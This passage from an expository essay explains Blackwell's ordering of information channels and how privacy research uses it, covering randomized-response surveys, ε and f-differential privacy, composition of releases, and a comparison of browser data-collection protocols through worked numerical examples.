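For example, the saboteur who wants faulty parts shipped and sound ones scrapped expects a payoff of 0.5 whether he always ships or always scraps, so the 80% channel can raise his expected payoff to at most 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. With two states, M − 1 is the channel's range, the largest possible gap between the chances of scrapping a faulty part and a sound one. M extends this limit to more than two states.

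The baseline is the fixed action that is best for the answerer, not what the reader would have done without an answer. The bound therefore doesn't restrict an answerer, such as the prosecutor, who wants the same action in every state.

An answerer can therefore gain only a limited amount by making a recipient's actions depend on the state, whoever the recipient is. But to limit how often the recipient takes a particular action, a developer would have to know how she responds to answers.

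### How privacy research uses the ordering

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have used illegal drugs. In a method that Américo and colleagues describe, each person secretly tosses a coin and answers honestly after heads or at random after tails. Each answer is right 75% of the time, so nobody can be sure about any one person, but the researcher can still estimate how many have used drugs. Browsers and phones use more elaborate versions of this method, called local differential privacy, to add noise to data before sending it.

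The usual privacy guarantee is a number ε, chosen so that no answer is more than e^ε times as likely in one state as in another. For the survey, the largest such ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Unlike M, this guarantee limits what an attacker can learn from any single answer. The two measures can also rank channels differently. The 90% channel has a ratio of 9, while the never-misses channel has no finite ratio because it never answers "sound" about a faulty part. The 90% channel is therefore more private by this standard but less private by M.

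A newer definition, f-differential privacy, replaces ε with a curve. For each rate of false alarms, the curve gives the lowest rate of misses an attacker can achieve when trying to tell two states apart. With the 80% channel, for example, the attacker can limit false alarms to 10% by ignoring half of all "faulty" answers, but then misses 60% of faulty parts. With the 90% channel, the attacker misses only 10% at the same false alarm rate.

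Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) prove in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* that, for two states, one channel is a garbling of another exactly when its curve is nowhere below the other's. Their proof uses attackers who gain 1 if they act in one state, lose h if they act in the other, and get nothing if they don't act. These attackers are the mechanics and inspectors with different thresholds who were enough to test Blackwell dominance for two states. The curves of the 90% and never-misses channels cross. At a false alarm rate of 10%, an attacker using the never-misses channel misses 80% of faulty parts. At a false alarm rate of 50%, he misses none with that channel but about 6% with the 90% channel.

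With more than two states, f-differential privacy compares the states in pairs, which is weaker than Blackwell's ordering. For example, the decisive AI dominates the hesitant one on every pair of states, but not on all three together.

The link to channels also makes it easier to work out what several releases of data reveal together. The standard rule adds up the ε values, which gives two independent survey answers from the same person a ratio of up to 9, the same as one answer through the 90% channel. But her two answers contradict each other 37.5% of the time and then reveal nothing, and an attacker who starts from even odds is still right only 75% of the time. Fernandes and colleagues keep this detail by turning each curve into a channel, combining the channels and turning the result back into a curve.

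Some privacy guarantees also allow a small probability δ of a larger leak. For two states, Fernandes and colleagues find the most revealing channel that a given guarantee permits. With probability δ it reveals the state, and otherwise it gives a noisy answer with a likelihood ratio of e^ε. A channel meets the guarantee exactly when it is a garbling of this one, so we can check the guarantee by comparing the two channels in Blackwell's ordering.

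Gonze and colleagues use Blackwell's ordering to compare seven protocols for collecting data, which researchers had mostly ranked by accuracy at a given ε. Some protocols that earlier work called optimal are incomparable with others or dominated by them.

We can apply their definitions to a browser that reports which of two home pages a person uses by sending one noisy bit for each page. Under a symmetric protocol, each bit is right 75% of the time. Under a protocol called "optimal", the bit for the page she uses is right half the time, and the other bit is right 90% of the time. Both protocols have a ratio of 9, and so the same ε. Under both, the two bits either single out one page, which is the right one 90% of the time, or reveal nothing. The symmetric protocol singles out a page 62.5% of the time, and the "optimal" one does so 50% of the time.

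The "optimal" protocol's reports are therefore a garbling of the symmetric protocol's, so they are at least as private against every attacker. But the company that collects them is also a recipient, so it can't learn more from them than from the symmetric protocol's reports, however well it analyses them.
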